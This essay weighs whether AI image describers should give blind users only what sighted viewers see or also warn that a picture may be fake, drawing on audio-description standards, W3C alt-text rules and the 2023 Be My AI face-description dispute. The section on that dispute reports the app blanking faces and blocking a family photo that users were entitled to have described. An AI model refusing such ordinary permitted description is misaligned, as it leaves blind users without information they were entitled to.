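# Equal access or added warnings: what AI image describers should tell blind users about fake pictures

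## Describing a fake picture to someone who cannot see it

Image description is the practice of putting a picture into words for people who are blind or have low vision (here called "blind users"). Blind users depend on descriptions to follow the news, shop and keep up with friends. AI systems now write many of these descriptions and make many of the pictures. A description of a fake picture can sound exactly like a description of a photograph, so the describer (the author, human assistant or AI system that supplies the words) has to choose whether to report only what a sighted person would see or also warn that the picture may not be genuine.

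An Instagram post showed Aitana Lopez visiting New York, with photos in the subway. Lopez is a virtual influencer, a fictional woman whose pictures come from an AI model. For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) used the post in interviews with sighted and blind people about AI-made media. One participant, a woman with some light perception, cited the post's description as a strength of the platform. The description was of an influencer model who "stands confidently against a black pillar in an urban subway station", and it did not mention AI.

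### How a description reaches the listener

Blind users mostly read with a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a screen aloud or sends them to a braille display. Screen readers work with text, so someone has to attach a description to a picture. The oldest method is alt text, which the person publishing the picture types into a field behind it. The screen reader speaks this text when it reaches the picture. Sighted visitors normally never come across it, and Instagram tells its users that only people with a screen reader will hear what they write.

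Most people who post images online don't write alt text for them. *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (Stangl, Morris and Gurari, 2020) cites a 2017 count in which 20% to 35% of images on popular websites had no description, and a 2018 count in which only 0.1% of images on Twitter had alt text. Platforms began using software to supply the missing descriptions. In 2018, Instagram introduced automatic alt text, which ran object recognition on a photo and gave the screen reader a list of items the photo might contain. Early descriptions had little detail. *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), an essay from the American Foundation for the Blind, gives "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass" as a typical example. Later software wrote the subway description, which is a full sentence with a pose, a setting and a mood.

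In the newest approach, blind people submit a photo to an app such as Be My Eyes or Seeing AI, hear a description and ask questions about it in ordinary language. Phone makers have since built the same feature into their screen readers. Apple (2026) announced in May that its screen reader, VoiceOver, would give detailed AI descriptions of images anywhere on the device, including scanned bills and personal records. By November, VoiceOver and its Android counterpart, TalkBack, both described images with AI as standard and allowed follow-up questions, according to the accessibility engineer 大塚 (2026) in *ベータ版PC-Talkerに追加されたAI機能*. The post is mainly about a test version of the Japanese screen reader PC-Talker, which sends the picture to Google's Gemini and speaks a description within seconds but doesn't allow follow-up questions.

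How a blind person gets a description affects their chance of detecting a fake. Alt text gives every listener the same fixed sentence. Someone using a conversational app could ask whether anything about the woman's hands looks odd, but a smooth sentence about a model and a pillar gives them no reason to ask.

### Synthetic, manipulated and out-of-context pictures

"Fake" covers at least three things here. One is a synthetic image, which an AI model makes from start to finish. In the Lopez picture, for example, the woman was not real and no camera photographed the station.

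A manipulated image is a real photograph that someone has altered to show something that was not there. Around 2016, the New York Times tweeted one to illustrate an article asking why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. It showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with his arm around the other. In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) ran the picture through captioning software, which described it, with low confidence, as a person holding a tennis racquet and missed both the statues and the alteration. The picture was a joke and was not meant to deceive anyone. Getting the joke depends on recognising that the picture is doctored, which sighted readers do at once because they know there is only one David.

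An out-of-context image is a genuine photograph presented as showing a different event, place or time. For example, someone might post a photograph of a flooded subway station as news of last night's storm, when the flood happened years ago in another city. A describer could get every detail of the picture right and the listener would still be misled, because the falsehood is in the claim beside it. A sighted reader may also be misled, unless a sign or train in the background reveals the location.

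The word "deepfake" blurs these distinctions. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) catalogues conflicting definitions from the research literature. Some cover whole images that a model generated, others cover only swapped faces or altered features, and only some require an intent to deceive. The Lopez picture is synthetic, but her profile discloses that she is an AI creation and the post has an AI label. The listener in the interview had not learned this from the description.

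### What goes missing in words

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), a study of ways to teach people to recognise AI images, gave participants the hints that fakes often have anatomical errors and often look a bit too perfect. Sighted people can learn to look for these faults, but blind users can apply the hints only if the description mentions details such as misshapen fingers or a glossy look.

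Describers can easily leave such things out because describing a picture mostly means naming what is in it. A hand with six fingers becomes "a hand", a poster covered in squiggles that only resemble letters becomes "a poster", and a woman with skin like polished wax becomes "a smiling woman". Each is a fair short description, but it omits the detail that might have made a viewer doubt the picture, so a picture that looks false can seem plausible to someone who only hears it described.

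A description keeps *what* a picture shows but loses much of *how* the picture shows it, so some evidence of a fake survives because an unlikely scene still sounds unlikely. Another post that Ide and colleagues used had AI images of the actor Will Smith dressed as a Muslim, with a made-up sermon, and they expected that blind participants might well recognise it as fiction from the text. A model in a subway station is an ordinary subject for Instagram, so a description of that picture gives no such clue.

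The subway picture is a slightly awkward example, though, because the researchers rated it difficult for both groups. They saw nothing suspicious in the description, but they also thought the image was so realistic that a sighted person would struggle to tell it was fake from one picture. The description therefore had little visual evidence to leave out, and the listener instead missed the disclosure around the picture.

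Participants also tended to invent details when a description clashed with its context. MacLeod and colleagues observed six blind Twitter users going through 14 tweets with automatic captions, after an explicit warning that some captions would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton mentioned opponents who say "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began with a statement of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the tweet and caption by supposing that the skateboarder was an older man. Another explained the doctored Davids by supposing that the tennis player might be gay. Six people is a small group, and the captions were far cruder than today's. Modern descriptions clash with their context less often. One participant said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of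 reference". *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), on AI tools for blind people who make 3D models, reports the same difficulty, that these users cannot independently confirm whether an AI system's visual output is accurate.

The clearest account of this loss comes from research on deaf viewers. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of falling for a fake. In "perceptual deception", a person could inspect the telltale signs but misses or misreads them. In "evidentiary absence", the signs are in a channel the person cannot reliably inspect. Captions can cause evidentiary absence because they convey a forged message without the flaws in the voice that delivered it.

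Eighty people each judged 30 video clips. When only the audio was fake, hearing participants caught 90.3% of the fakes and deaf participants without cochlear implants caught 41.2%. Those deaf participants called real clips fake about as often, so they were in effect not detecting the forged voices. Hard-of-hearing participants, who had partial access to the sound, did as well as the hearing group.

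The percentages for deaf viewers watching video should not be applied to blind people and still pictures, but the two cases have the same structure. A sighted person who mistakes the subway picture for a photograph has suffered perceptual deception if there was a flaw to find. A blind person who hears only the alt text never had the chance to find it. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that an attacker targeting deaf people doesn't need a good imitation of the voice. By the same reasoning, a picture meant to fool blind people doesn't need to look convincing, as long as its description sounds convincing.

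### Two rules and four things to report

One answer to all this is the parity principle. As a rule for describers, it reads:

*Tell the listener what a sighted viewer sees, and nothing more.*

The other is the compensatory view:

*Tell the listener what a sighted viewer sees, and also supply the judgment about authenticity that sighted viewers draw from visual cues.*

"Equal access" and "added warnings" are labels for positions that people mostly take in passing. Few authors have argued for either at length when writing about fakes. *From Provenance to Aberrations* (Das, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2024), for instance, points to areas where accessibility guidelines could expand to cover AI images. Blind people in the Instagram interviews expressed both views. One, a digital accessibility specialist, said that disclosing AI is "not the job of alt text", which she understood as describing visual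 elements. Her other reasons were that she distrusted automatic descriptions, one of which had turned the dog in her lap into a child and a cat, and that alt text doesn't work for video. Another participant suggested instead that automatic descriptions could include a statement that "this image is AI".

To see where the two rules really part, it helps to separate the things a describer could report.

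A *visible cue* is something in the picture that suggests it is fake, such as a malformed hand. A *visible label* is a notice that sighted people can read on or beside the picture, such as Instagram's "AI info". A *hidden mark* is a record of the picture's origin that only software can read. It may be data in the file that is cryptographically signed so that software can detect tampering, as in the C2PA standard, or a watermark too faint to see. A *verdict* is the describer's own statement that the picture is, or probably is, fake.

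Here is what each rule would have the describer say about the subway picture.

| What there is to report | In the subway post | Under the parity principle | Under the compensatory view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible cue | Little or nothing | Nothing. If a hand were malformed: "her left hand has six fingers" | The same, plus what the cue suggests |
| Visible label | "AI info", near the account name | "Instagram labels this post 'AI info'" | The same |
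| Hidden mark | Possible | Nothing | If software finds one: "the file records that an AI tool made this image" |
| Verdict | None in the alt text | Nothing | "This is probably an AI-generated image, not a photograph" |

A parity describer would say something like, "An influencer model stands against a black pillar in a subway station. Instagram labels the post 'AI info'." A compensatory describer would add, "The woman is probably AI-generated," and would mention any hidden mark that supported this.

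The alt text that the participant heard falls short of both. A sighted viewer of the post could read the label, so equal access requires the describer to pass it on. Alt text could reasonably cover only the picture and leave out the label on the surrounding screen if screen reader users got the label some other way, but blind participants in these interviews mostly missed the platforms' labels. Equal access also applies to cues in the picture, so if a sixth finger is visible, the description should mention it rather than just say "a hand".

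The main remaining dispute is over hidden watermarks and verdicts on whether a picture is fake. A parity describer has no reason to provide either, because a sighted person looking at the post can't see the watermark and isn't given a verdict. A compensatory describer has reason to provide both, on the view that listeners should get something to make up for not seeing the picture.

The line between what parity covers and what is disputed is less clear than it looks in the table. When Instagram's software detects certain embedded signals in an image, Instagram adds a visible label. The picture hasn't changed, but parity now covers information that was in the disputed part of the table while it was hidden. A platform can therefore settle some of the argument by deciding what to display.

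Parity also depends on which sighted viewer is used for comparison. Instagram's phone app alternated the "AI info" label with the location in the same spot, and a sighted participant noticed that you might see the AI notice on one look and "New York" on the next. If parity means reporting what a viewer happens to notice at a glance, a describer could honestly give the location and leave out the AI label. It seems much better to report everything a viewer could find, including both the label and the location, because otherwise the listener misses whatever that viewer overlooked.

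No description can include every detail in a picture, so a describer has to choose which ones to mention. If the describer says "her skin is unusually smooth," the listener will wonder why that detail was included. Mentioning a visible sign of fakery therefore already suggests that the picture may be fake, even when the description covers only what can be seen.

A listener who is told that a picture is fake has to decide how far to trust whoever made that judgment. Some of the people Stangl and colleagues interviewed wanted no opinions from a describer; one, talking about dating sites, did not want "a third party" telling him who was handsome. Others said they would be more willing to ask someone they knew for such an evaluation. They were talking about looks rather than fakes. Whether an image is AI-made has a right answer in a way that beauty does not, but a describer still has to judge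 it.

The subway picture is also a problem for the compensatory view, if one takes its rule literally. Under that rule, the describer should supply the judgment that sighted viewers draw from visual cues. This picture has hardly any cues, so sighted viewers would draw no such judgment and the describer would have nothing to make up for. A describer who says the woman is AI-generated must be relying on the label, a hidden mark or detection software, and is telling the blind listener more than a sighted person could get from the picture itself. That may well be a good thing to do, but it needs a different defence from the claim that blind people should have what sighted people have.

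### Four meanings of "equal access"

Both sides can say they want equal access because the phrase is vague. One person Stangl and colleagues interviewed, who was complaining about product photos on Amazon, defined accessibility as getting information from an image "comparable to how a sighted person would get that information". AFB speaks of "equivalent access to meaning", but neither definition settles what to do about a fake.

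Equal access could mean *the same content*, so that the listener learns who and what is in the picture. The subway alt text did fairly well by that standard, since she knew about the model, the pillar and the station. On a product page or in a family album, that might be all anyone wants.

Parity could mean *the same evidence*, so that the listener gets whatever a sighted person could use to judge the picture, including the AI label and any odd fingers. The alt text did not meet this standard. This is the most demanding plausible reading of the parity principle, and a describer can only approximate it, because a sighted viewer can look again at smooth skin on a screen and change their mind about it, while a listener has only the words "smooth skin".

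Helping blind people reach *the same conclusions* as sighted people is an attractive goal when sighted people see through a fake, as readers of the New York Times presumably did with the embracing Davids. Calling that picture "a digitally altered image" would tell blind readers what sighted readers could already see. But sighted people often get it wrong. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that people sorting difficult pictures into real and AI-made were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. If most viewers take Lopez for a real woman, a describer who aims at the same conclusions should let blind listeners think so too, which hardly anyone who asks for equal access can have in mind.

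The remaining meaning is *the same protection from deception*. Blind and sighted people have it if they are fooled equally often, whatever each group saw or heard. This is the meaning that can justify telling a blind listener about a hidden mark, or giving them a verdict, when sighted viewers get neither, since a person who lacks one kind of evidence may need another to be equally safe. If a label that blind people can find protects them equally well, no verdict is needed.

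Protecting blind users must also include protecting them from needless doubt about real pictures. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants called 29.7% of authentic clips fake, compared with 11.2% for hearing participants. This gap was larger than the gap in how often the two groups believed fakes. Participants knew they were being tested on fakes, which probably made them warier than they would be at home. Still, a describer that attached "may be AI-generated" to every picture would miss no fakes but would leave blind users unable to rely on a genuine photograph of a friend in a subway station.

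## The "say what you see" rule in audio description and alt text

The parity principle is older than AI pictures and comes from audio description, the spoken commentary that tells blind people what is happening on a stage or screen, usually during gaps in the dialogue. Joel Snyder, an American describer and trainer who was involved near the beginning, recalls its early days in American University's *When Hearing is Believing*. He was a volunteer reader at a Washington radio station for blind listeners when the station proposed that someone describe plays at a local theatre, Arena Stage. They first described a play there in the summer of 1981, Shaw's *Major Barbara*.

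Snyder's rule, "What you see is what you say", appears in the American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009), a working draft from a committee that included him. Instead of saying "He is furious", a describer should say that the man is clenching his fist and let the listener interpret it. A describer who thinks someone looks nervous should instead report what gave that impression, such as her twisting a napkin. The University of Illinois' *Learning To See*, a set of notes for new describers, repeats the fist example and compares the ideal describer to a "verbal camera lens".

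The committee applied this rule strictly. The describer reports a woman running through a field in white mist, not "It's a dream", and a head lolling back and eyes closing, not a death. The committee points out that a person's age isn't visible either, though it allows "in her late forties" when time is short. By these standards, the alt text on the subway post was a poor description, even apart from the question of AI. It said the influencer was standing "confidently", and Snyder would want to know what about her stance looked confident.

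The rule is widespread. Schaeffer-Lacroix, Reviers and Di Giovanni note in *Beyond Objectivity in Audio Description* (2023) that "say what you see" is a "fundamental rule" on the Council's website. "Describe what you see" is also the first rule in the *Audio Description Tip Sheet* from DCMP, an American programme for accessible educational media. However, the rule had little testing behind it. The 2009 committee acknowledged that its source documents came from years of practice and mostly not from scientific research.

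### Leaving the conclusion to the listener

Snyder bases the rule on respect for blind people. He told American University that they have perfectly good brains and "want to make their own inferences and assumptions". Schaeffer-Lacroix and colleagues also identify the listener's autonomy as the main reason for asking describers to be objective.

Describers have good reason to mention a man's clenched fist rather than call him furious. The fist could mean rage, pain or an effort not to cry. Sighted people decide which from the rest of the scene and may change their minds later. Listeners can do the same if they hear about the fist. If they hear only "furious", they can't tell what the describer saw and have no way to notice if the describer misread the man.

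The same reasoning applies to fakes. Someone who hears only "this picture is fake" can't tell whether the describer counted six fingers or just found the lighting odd. But the argument assumes that listeners can draw the right conclusion from the details. Nearly everyone knows that clenched fists suggest anger, but far fewer people know that extra fingers suggest an AI-generated image. Those who don't know this can't tell from a mention of extra fingers that the picture may be fake.

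The rule also bars describers from sharing information that the sighted audience doesn't have, even when sharing it involves no interpretation. If a show starts late, the American Council of the Blind wants the describer to report what sighted people in the seats can see, such as a curtain caught on the scenery, but not anything heard over the backstage intercom. If a stage manager announces over the intercom that an actor is ill, the describer doesn't repeat it, even though doing so would leave listeners free to draw their own conclusions.

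A hidden mark is a lot like the intercom. "The file records that an AI tool made this image" is a factual report, and people generally reason better with more facts. So the autonomy argument counts against verdicts but gives no reason to withhold hidden marks. A defender of parity who wants to withhold them has to argue that blind people shouldn't know more than the sighted people around them. That argument is reasonable in a theatre, where the audience is sharing an event. The committee wants everyone to learn surprises together, so describers call a character in disguise "the man" until the play reveals that he is John. The same arrangement seems to help no one when the surprise is that a news picture is fake.

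Reading out visible labels also has a precedent in the theatre. A describer may read out the plot synopsis from the printed programme, but should say where it came from, so that listeners know everyone has it and don't take it for special help. Similarly, an image describer that says "Instagram labels this post 'AI info'" passes on what other people can read and names the source, without vouching for the label.

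### The web standard: equivalent purpose

Unlike Snyder's rule, the official test for alt text depends on the image's purpose. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main technical standards for the web, requires most images to have "a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose". W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* gives the example of a picture of the world. On a travel site, where the picture links to the international section, its alt text is "International Travel". On a university site, the same picture gets "International Campuses". Snyder's rule would have a describer mention only the globe, which neither text includes.

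W3C also lets describers go beyond visible details like the clenched fist. For a bar chart, it recommends a longer description that gives the trends and implications a viewer could get from the chart. By that standard, saying that a picture is fake is arguably part of the describer's job if viewers can readily see that it is. Under Snyder's rule, the describer would still give only the visible evidence.

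In December 2007, the test in W3C's draft was a text alternative that "presents equivalent information", according to W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0* (2007). By the following April, W3C's *Non-text Content* (2008) used an "equivalent purpose" test instead. The change matters little for most pictures, but it matters a good deal for fakes, because a sixth finger is certainly information, but whether it is relevant to the picture's purpose depends on why the picture is there.

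W3C gives the example of a news photograph in which two leaders shake hands at a summit, and recommends the alt text "President X of Country X shakes hands with Prime Minister Y of country Y." That seems right for a genuine photograph, because the picture is there as evidence that the two met, and the alt text gives a blind reader the same fact.

Suppose that an AI model made the picture and the two never met. A literal description ("two men in suits shake hands in front of flags") is still true of the picture, but the W3C-style sentence is a false news report. A sighted reader can inspect the picture for signs that it is fake, while a blind reader has only the describer's word that the handshake took place. When a picture serves as evidence, describing it by its purpose replaces that evidence with the describer's own claim about what happened, and the describer may not realise they are making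 one.

The test's requirements therefore depend on who published the picture. On a fact-checking page, the purpose is to show readers a fake, so alt text that leaves out "AI-generated" fails the test. An editor who has been fooled will write the plain handshake sentence in good faith. A hoaxer's purpose is to deceive, so alt text with the equivalent purpose would deceive blind readers too. W3C presumably wasn't thinking of hoaxers, but a test based on the publisher's purpose can't protect readers from a publisher who wants to deceive them.

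The test suits AI apps even less well, because an app that describes a picture on request usually doesn't know why someone published it. The app might do better to go by the listener's purpose. Someone who photographs a newspaper page to find out whether the summit happened mostly wants to know whether the picture is genuine. But W3C wrote its test for people who make web pages, and it covers only content "presented to the user", which presumably excludes an invisible watermark.

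### Kleege's objection

Describers wrote most of these rules for blind people, and some blind people dislike them. Georgina Kleege, who is blind and teaches writing and disability studies at Berkeley, argues in *Audio Description Described* (2016) that the codified guidelines rest on "problematic assumptions about what blind people can understand and should know" about visual things. She calls herself skeptical of current practice, even hostile to it, but concedes that her criticism is weakened because she can't see what she's missing.

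Kleege doubts that description works the way its defenders think. The American Council of the Blind says describers should aim to create an image in the listener's mind. Schaeffer-Lacroix and colleagues quote an earlier article in which Kleege calls it a "shaky assumption" that words will put a picture in a blind person's mind's eye, which the person can then judge independently. If she is right, the autonomy argument is somewhat weaker, because the listener is judging a few sentences that someone else chose, and those may leave out what an independent judgment would need.

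Snyder tells describers to be objective and also to select what matters most. Kleege and Wallin (2015) respond in *Audio Description as a Pedagogical Tool* that selecting already expresses the describer's own interpretations and values. Snyder could answer that some descriptions are still more interpretive than others, and "clenches his fist" does leave more open than "is furious". But the objection is stronger for fakes, because a describer who mentions the pillar and the station but skips the fingers has obeyed the rule in every sentence and still settled the question of authenticity for the listener.

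Thompson (2018), in *Audio Description*, gives an example of a description that leaves out a visible object. *Across Still Water* is a short documentary about John, who is losing his sight and doesn't want to use a white cane. As he talks in a pub with a friend who has a guide dog, the film cuts to a folded white cane on the table. It can't belong to either man, and it is gone in the wider shot. The director had put it there as a symbol, but the audio description didn't mention it. The omission came to light because Thompson and a colleague played the described version to a mixed audience, and the sighted people could point out what the description had missed. Objects that make no sense where they are, like this cane, are easy to leave out because they don't help the listener follow the scene, but in a synthetic picture they may be the best evidence that it is fake.

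Kleege's most useful point for fake pictures is about artifice. The American Council of the Blind asks theatre describers to help maintain the illusion by talking about John, not the actor playing him, and asks film describers to avoid terms such as "close-up". Thompson quotes Kleege's complaint that this makes blind audiences seem "less interested in or even aware of the artifice of film". In a theatre the habit is at worst patronising, since the audience knows it is watching a play. On a news feed, nothing tells the listener that the scene may be invented, so a describer who reports only the scene ("a woman stands in a subway station") maintains an illusion the listener never agreed to. The theatre guidance makes an exception for plays that call attention to their own theatricality, but a convincing fake hides its artifice.

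Her work with Wallin also includes a story that raises a difficulty for the literal rule, although they tell it for another reason. In one of Kleege's writing classes, a student saw Raymond Carver's author photo on a book and said he hadn't expected him to look like that. She asked what surprised him, and he couldn't say. The class eventually traced the surprise to Carver's expression, posture and clothing. Sighted people may well react to fakes in the same way, sensing that something is off before they can name it. Until the describer works out what it is, the rule lets them report only the pillar and the station.

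### An experiment with "creative" description

In *Creative description* (2017), published in the British Journal of Visual Impairment, Agnieszka Walczak and Louise Fryer tested whether blind audiences prefer the literal style. They played blind and partially sighted people two fragments of a naturalistic drama. The standard description followed the principle of objectivity. The creative one mentioned camera work and described the characters, their actions and the key scenes subjectively. According to the slides in Walczak (2017), *Presence as a tool for measuring the effectiveness of audio description*, the sample was 36 people, all Polish.

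The researchers used a questionnaire to measure "presence", the feeling of being immersed in the scene. The questionnaire covers the sense of physical space, engagement, how natural and believable the content seems, and ill effects such as dizziness. Participants overall reported more presence with creative description, and it seemed more natural, especially to people who had recently lost their sight. Most of the advantage Walczak reports was on the emotional scales, and men in particular preferred the creative version.

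This is decent evidence against the claim that blind people don't want a describer's interpretation, but the study was small, used a drama, and didn't require participants to find out whether anything was true. The higher score for naturalness is a little worrying, because if a describer's moods and judgments make a scene more believable, they may do the same for a fake. The researchers didn't test this, but a model who "stands confidently" sounds more like a real woman than one with her chin raised and her arms at her sides.

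The profession has been loosening the rule. Schaeffer-Lacroix and colleagues report that French guidelines from 2020 call objectivity impossible, and that the British regulator Ofcom proposed in 2023 to drop its advice that description be impersonal. They also cite Alejandro Romero-Muñoz, who classified about a fifth of the elements in the descriptions of four Spanish Netflix productions as subjective. These changes concern style and enjoyment, and permission to call a man furious doesn't extend to calling a picture fake. A viewer who disagrees about the man's mood loses little, but a wrong judgement about whether a news picture is fake misinforms people about the world.

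### When appearance doesn't settle the matter

Saying what race or gender a person in a picture is, or whether they are disabled, is closer to a verdict on authenticity, and describers have already had to deal with it. For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The interviewees wanted to hear more about people's appearance than descriptions usually gave, a demand that arose again in 2023 over faces in Be My AI. They were also wary of having such details in every description, and had both hopes and fears about AI systems supplying them.

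When a description leaves out a character's race, blind viewers may have to guess it. In Fringe of Colour's *Screen Representation Through Audio Description*, Thomas Reid explains that he can guess from accent and phrasing, but these are assumptions, while sighted viewers have the information on the screen. Describers who guess can also get a person's race or gender wrong, even when looking straight at them. The people Bennett and colleagues interviewed offered a compromise, in which describers can use a person's own term if they know how the person identifies, and can otherwise describe skin tone, hair and clothes.

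The same approach works quite well for the subway picture. A describer who has read Aitana Lopez's profile can call her an AI creation and say how they know. Without the profile or a label, the describer should describe what is visible. Bennett and colleagues also warn against treating sight as confirmation of a person's identity. That warning applies at least as strongly to pictures, because most of a picture's relevant history isn't visible in it.

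The comparison fails in one respect. A describer can normally take people's word for their own gender because they have special authority over it, but a publisher has no such authority over whether a picture is real. The label "This is an AI image" is usually safe to repeat, since few people gain by saying so falsely. "This is a genuine photograph" is less reliable because a hoaxer would write it too.

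### Six fingers, "fake" and "photo"

Some descriptions of fake pictures are easy to judge by Snyder's rule. A describer can say "Her left hand has six fingers" because the fingers are visible, but not "This is fake," because viewers can only infer that from what they see.

Guidelines from the European project ADLAB, which Schaeffer-Lacroix and colleagues cite as an alternative to strict objectivity, allow a range from describing what is visible, through naming its meaning, to explaining it. For the hand, that might run from "six fingers" to "a malformed hand" to "a fault common in AI images". Describers have good reason to start with the fingers, whatever they add, because some people are born with six. For a real photograph of such a person, "six fingers" is true, "malformed" is insulting and "fake" is wrong. A describer can then add "which may be a sign of AI", and a listener who has heard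 about the fingers can still disagree.

The word "photo" is harder to apply by sight alone. Under both the American Council of the Blind's guidance and the University of Illinois notes, describers should specify whether an image is a photograph and whether it is in colour or black and white. A describer can see whether an image is in colour, but calling it a photograph is a claim about its origin, that a camera made it from light in front of the lens. A synthetic image can look the same with no camera and no subway station. A describer who calls the Lopez picture "a photo of a woman in a subway station" has said that the woman and the station were once in front of a lens. That may be the most important claim in the sentence for a listener trying to work out what is real, though the describer probably thought of it as a neutral way to begin.

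Switching to "image" avoids the false claim but loses information. Sighted people can tell at a glance that a picture looks like a photograph and not like a cartoon or a watercolour, and "image" doesn't convey that. If describers say "photo" for pictures they trust and "image" for the rest, only listeners who know the convention will understand that the noun shows whether the describer trusts the picture. "It looks like a photograph" is literal and accurate but clumsy, and using it for every holiday snapshot would make listeners wonder what was wrong with the picture.

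Under the committee's draft, describers should call someone a mother or a brother-in-law only if the relationship is known, and the same condition could apply to the word "photo". A describer with good reason to think a picture is a photo, for instance because the user has just taken it, can call it one. In museums, the draft has describers give the artist, date, medium and technique from the label beside the work, and nobody objects that the date isn't visible in the work itself. "AI-generated image" is also a statement of medium, and a describer who has it from a label or profile could give it just as routinely. For pictures of unknown origin, "looks like a photograph" seems worth the awkward wording if the picture is offered as news, but probably not in a shoe advertisement.

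Using the word "photo" carefully doesn't help much with manipulated or out-of-context pictures. The picture of the embracing Davids was made from real photographs, so "photo" is only partly accurate, and the description has to mention the alteration some other way. The picture of the flooded subway station is a real photo from years ago, so calling it a photo is correct but doesn't correct the false date.

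## Be My AI and the missing faces, 2023

The "say what you see" rule keeps describers from saying too much. In 2023, blind users of Be My AI complained instead that it left out faces, which anyone looking at the pictures could see.

Since 2015, the Be My Eyes app had connected blind people by video call to sighted volunteers, who described what the camera showed. In March 2023 the company began testing Be My AI, a feature that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to write the descriptions and answer follow-up questions. The pilot had nearly 200 testers until early August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model's image features. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

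Jonathan Mosen, an early tester who lives in Wellington, New Zealand, and heads an employment agency, recalls in Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* that he used the feature to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom. He also tried it on a social media picture with the text "woman with blond hair looking happy". He learned that she wore a dark blue shirt and was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could ask about her shoes. By July, he no longer got any information about faces, only a notice that they were obscured for privacy. Mosen felt he should have the same access as a sighted person.

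Be My AI began describing faces again on 8 September, but three days later the restrictions returned in a much stricter form. Testers compared notes in the comments under AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on a site for blind Apple users. One had a portrait of his nephew holding a dog, and an earlier description had mentioned the boy's smile. When he tried the photo again, Be My AI no longer described even the dog, and he got only a notice that the image "was blocked because it may contain sensitive content". Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used the same OpenAI technology, still blurred faces but described everything else.

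Testers disagreed about how angry to be. One complained that the companies were acting like parents deciding what children may hear. Another thought the app should describe "anything the human eye can see" but didn't expect that to happen. A third told the complainers to be grateful for a free app or build their own. Much of this argument was about nudity, which the app also declined to describe, but both sides were arguing about whether it should describe whatever sighted people can freely look at.

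Be My Eyes responded on 18 September in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It attributed the blurring to OpenAI's engine and to "legitimate privacy considerations", and sided with its users, who had hoped for the information "a sighted person obtains from just looking around". Without it, they had trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos. The company said it was asking for basic descriptions of faces, not facial identification, which raised legal issues that would take longer to resolve.

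Face descriptions returned the next morning, shortly after an update to the app's privacy policy. David Redmond, who told the story for the charity Vision Ireland, asked the chief executive what had happened and learned only that the feature was currently working.

### What OpenAI was worried about, and what it allowed

OpenAI had decent reasons for caution. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, which includes a "faceprint". Lawsuits were a real risk. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* cites P.M. v. OpenAI, in which users accused the company of breaking the Illinois law. A company has to process a person's face even to produce a description that doesn't identify him, such as "a man with a grey beard".

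The line between describing and identifying people was also less clear in the software than in principle, because the same model could do both. It recognised people with a large online presence, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Be My AI once gave Redmond someone's name unasked. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporter who interviewed Mosen that the model might misname someone on the verge of fame. The company also worried that the model would misstate people's gender or emotions. OpenAI's competitors were at least as careful. Google's Bard chatbot deleted any uploaded picture of a person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. Bing hid the face but offered tips on finding the person through an image search, which weakened the privacy protection.

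OpenAI published its system card on 25 September, the day Be My AI began rolling out to the public. The company wrote that it was designing safeguards to let the Be My Eyes product describe "features of faces and people" without naming anyone. In general, it had trained the model to refuse requests to identify people, to state sensitive traits such as age and race, or to make what it called ungrounded inferences, such as guessing someone's personality type. It left open whether blind people should get "special consideration" under such rules.

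In practice, users seem to have got some description of faces. In November 2023, the ethicist Oliver Bendel tried the app on photos of himself and his home. It described his clothes and glasses, estimated people's ages and added, "He seems to be relaxed" (Bendel, 2024, *How Can Generative AI Enhance the Well-being of Blind?*). These were one man's informal tests, but the app gave much more detail than a blurred face would allow.

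Describing a face no longer appears to need a special arrangement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban building facial recognition databases without consent and identifying people in public spaces in real time. They also ban inferring "sensitive attributes" to classify people, which leaves some doubt about traits such as race, but they don't ban describing a face. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* also doesn't list people among the things the chatbot has trouble with. Naming people is still restricted, at least in the models for which OpenAI has published tests. OpenAI (2025) trained its o3 and o4-mini models to refuse to identify a person from an image. Both passed every ordinary test, and o3 passed 95% of those designed to trick it.

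### A minimum and a maximum

The users' demand in 2023 was a minimum:

*The listener should get at least what a sighted viewer gets.*

The parity principle includes that demand and adds a maximum:

*The listener should get at most what a sighted viewer gets.*

Objecting to getting less information than sighted people doesn't mean agreeing never to get more. In 2023 the question of a maximum hardly arose, because Be My AI was so far below the minimum. But in the same statement, Be My Eyes spoke of its community's desire "to know as much about the world around them as possible", which suggests no maximum. The faces dispute therefore supports the parity principle only as a minimum.

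The settlement also fell short of the minimum. A sighted person recognises her sister in a photo and the president on the news just by looking. If the listener should get at least as much, the describer should name them both. OpenAI conceded this when it said it hoped someday to let blind people identify others "just like sighted people do". The same argument doesn't cover strangers, whom sighted people can't name by looking. OpenAI's distinction between describing and identifying people is a sensible compromise on privacy, but it doesn't match the difference between what sighted people can and can't learn by looking.

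### The case for a maximum

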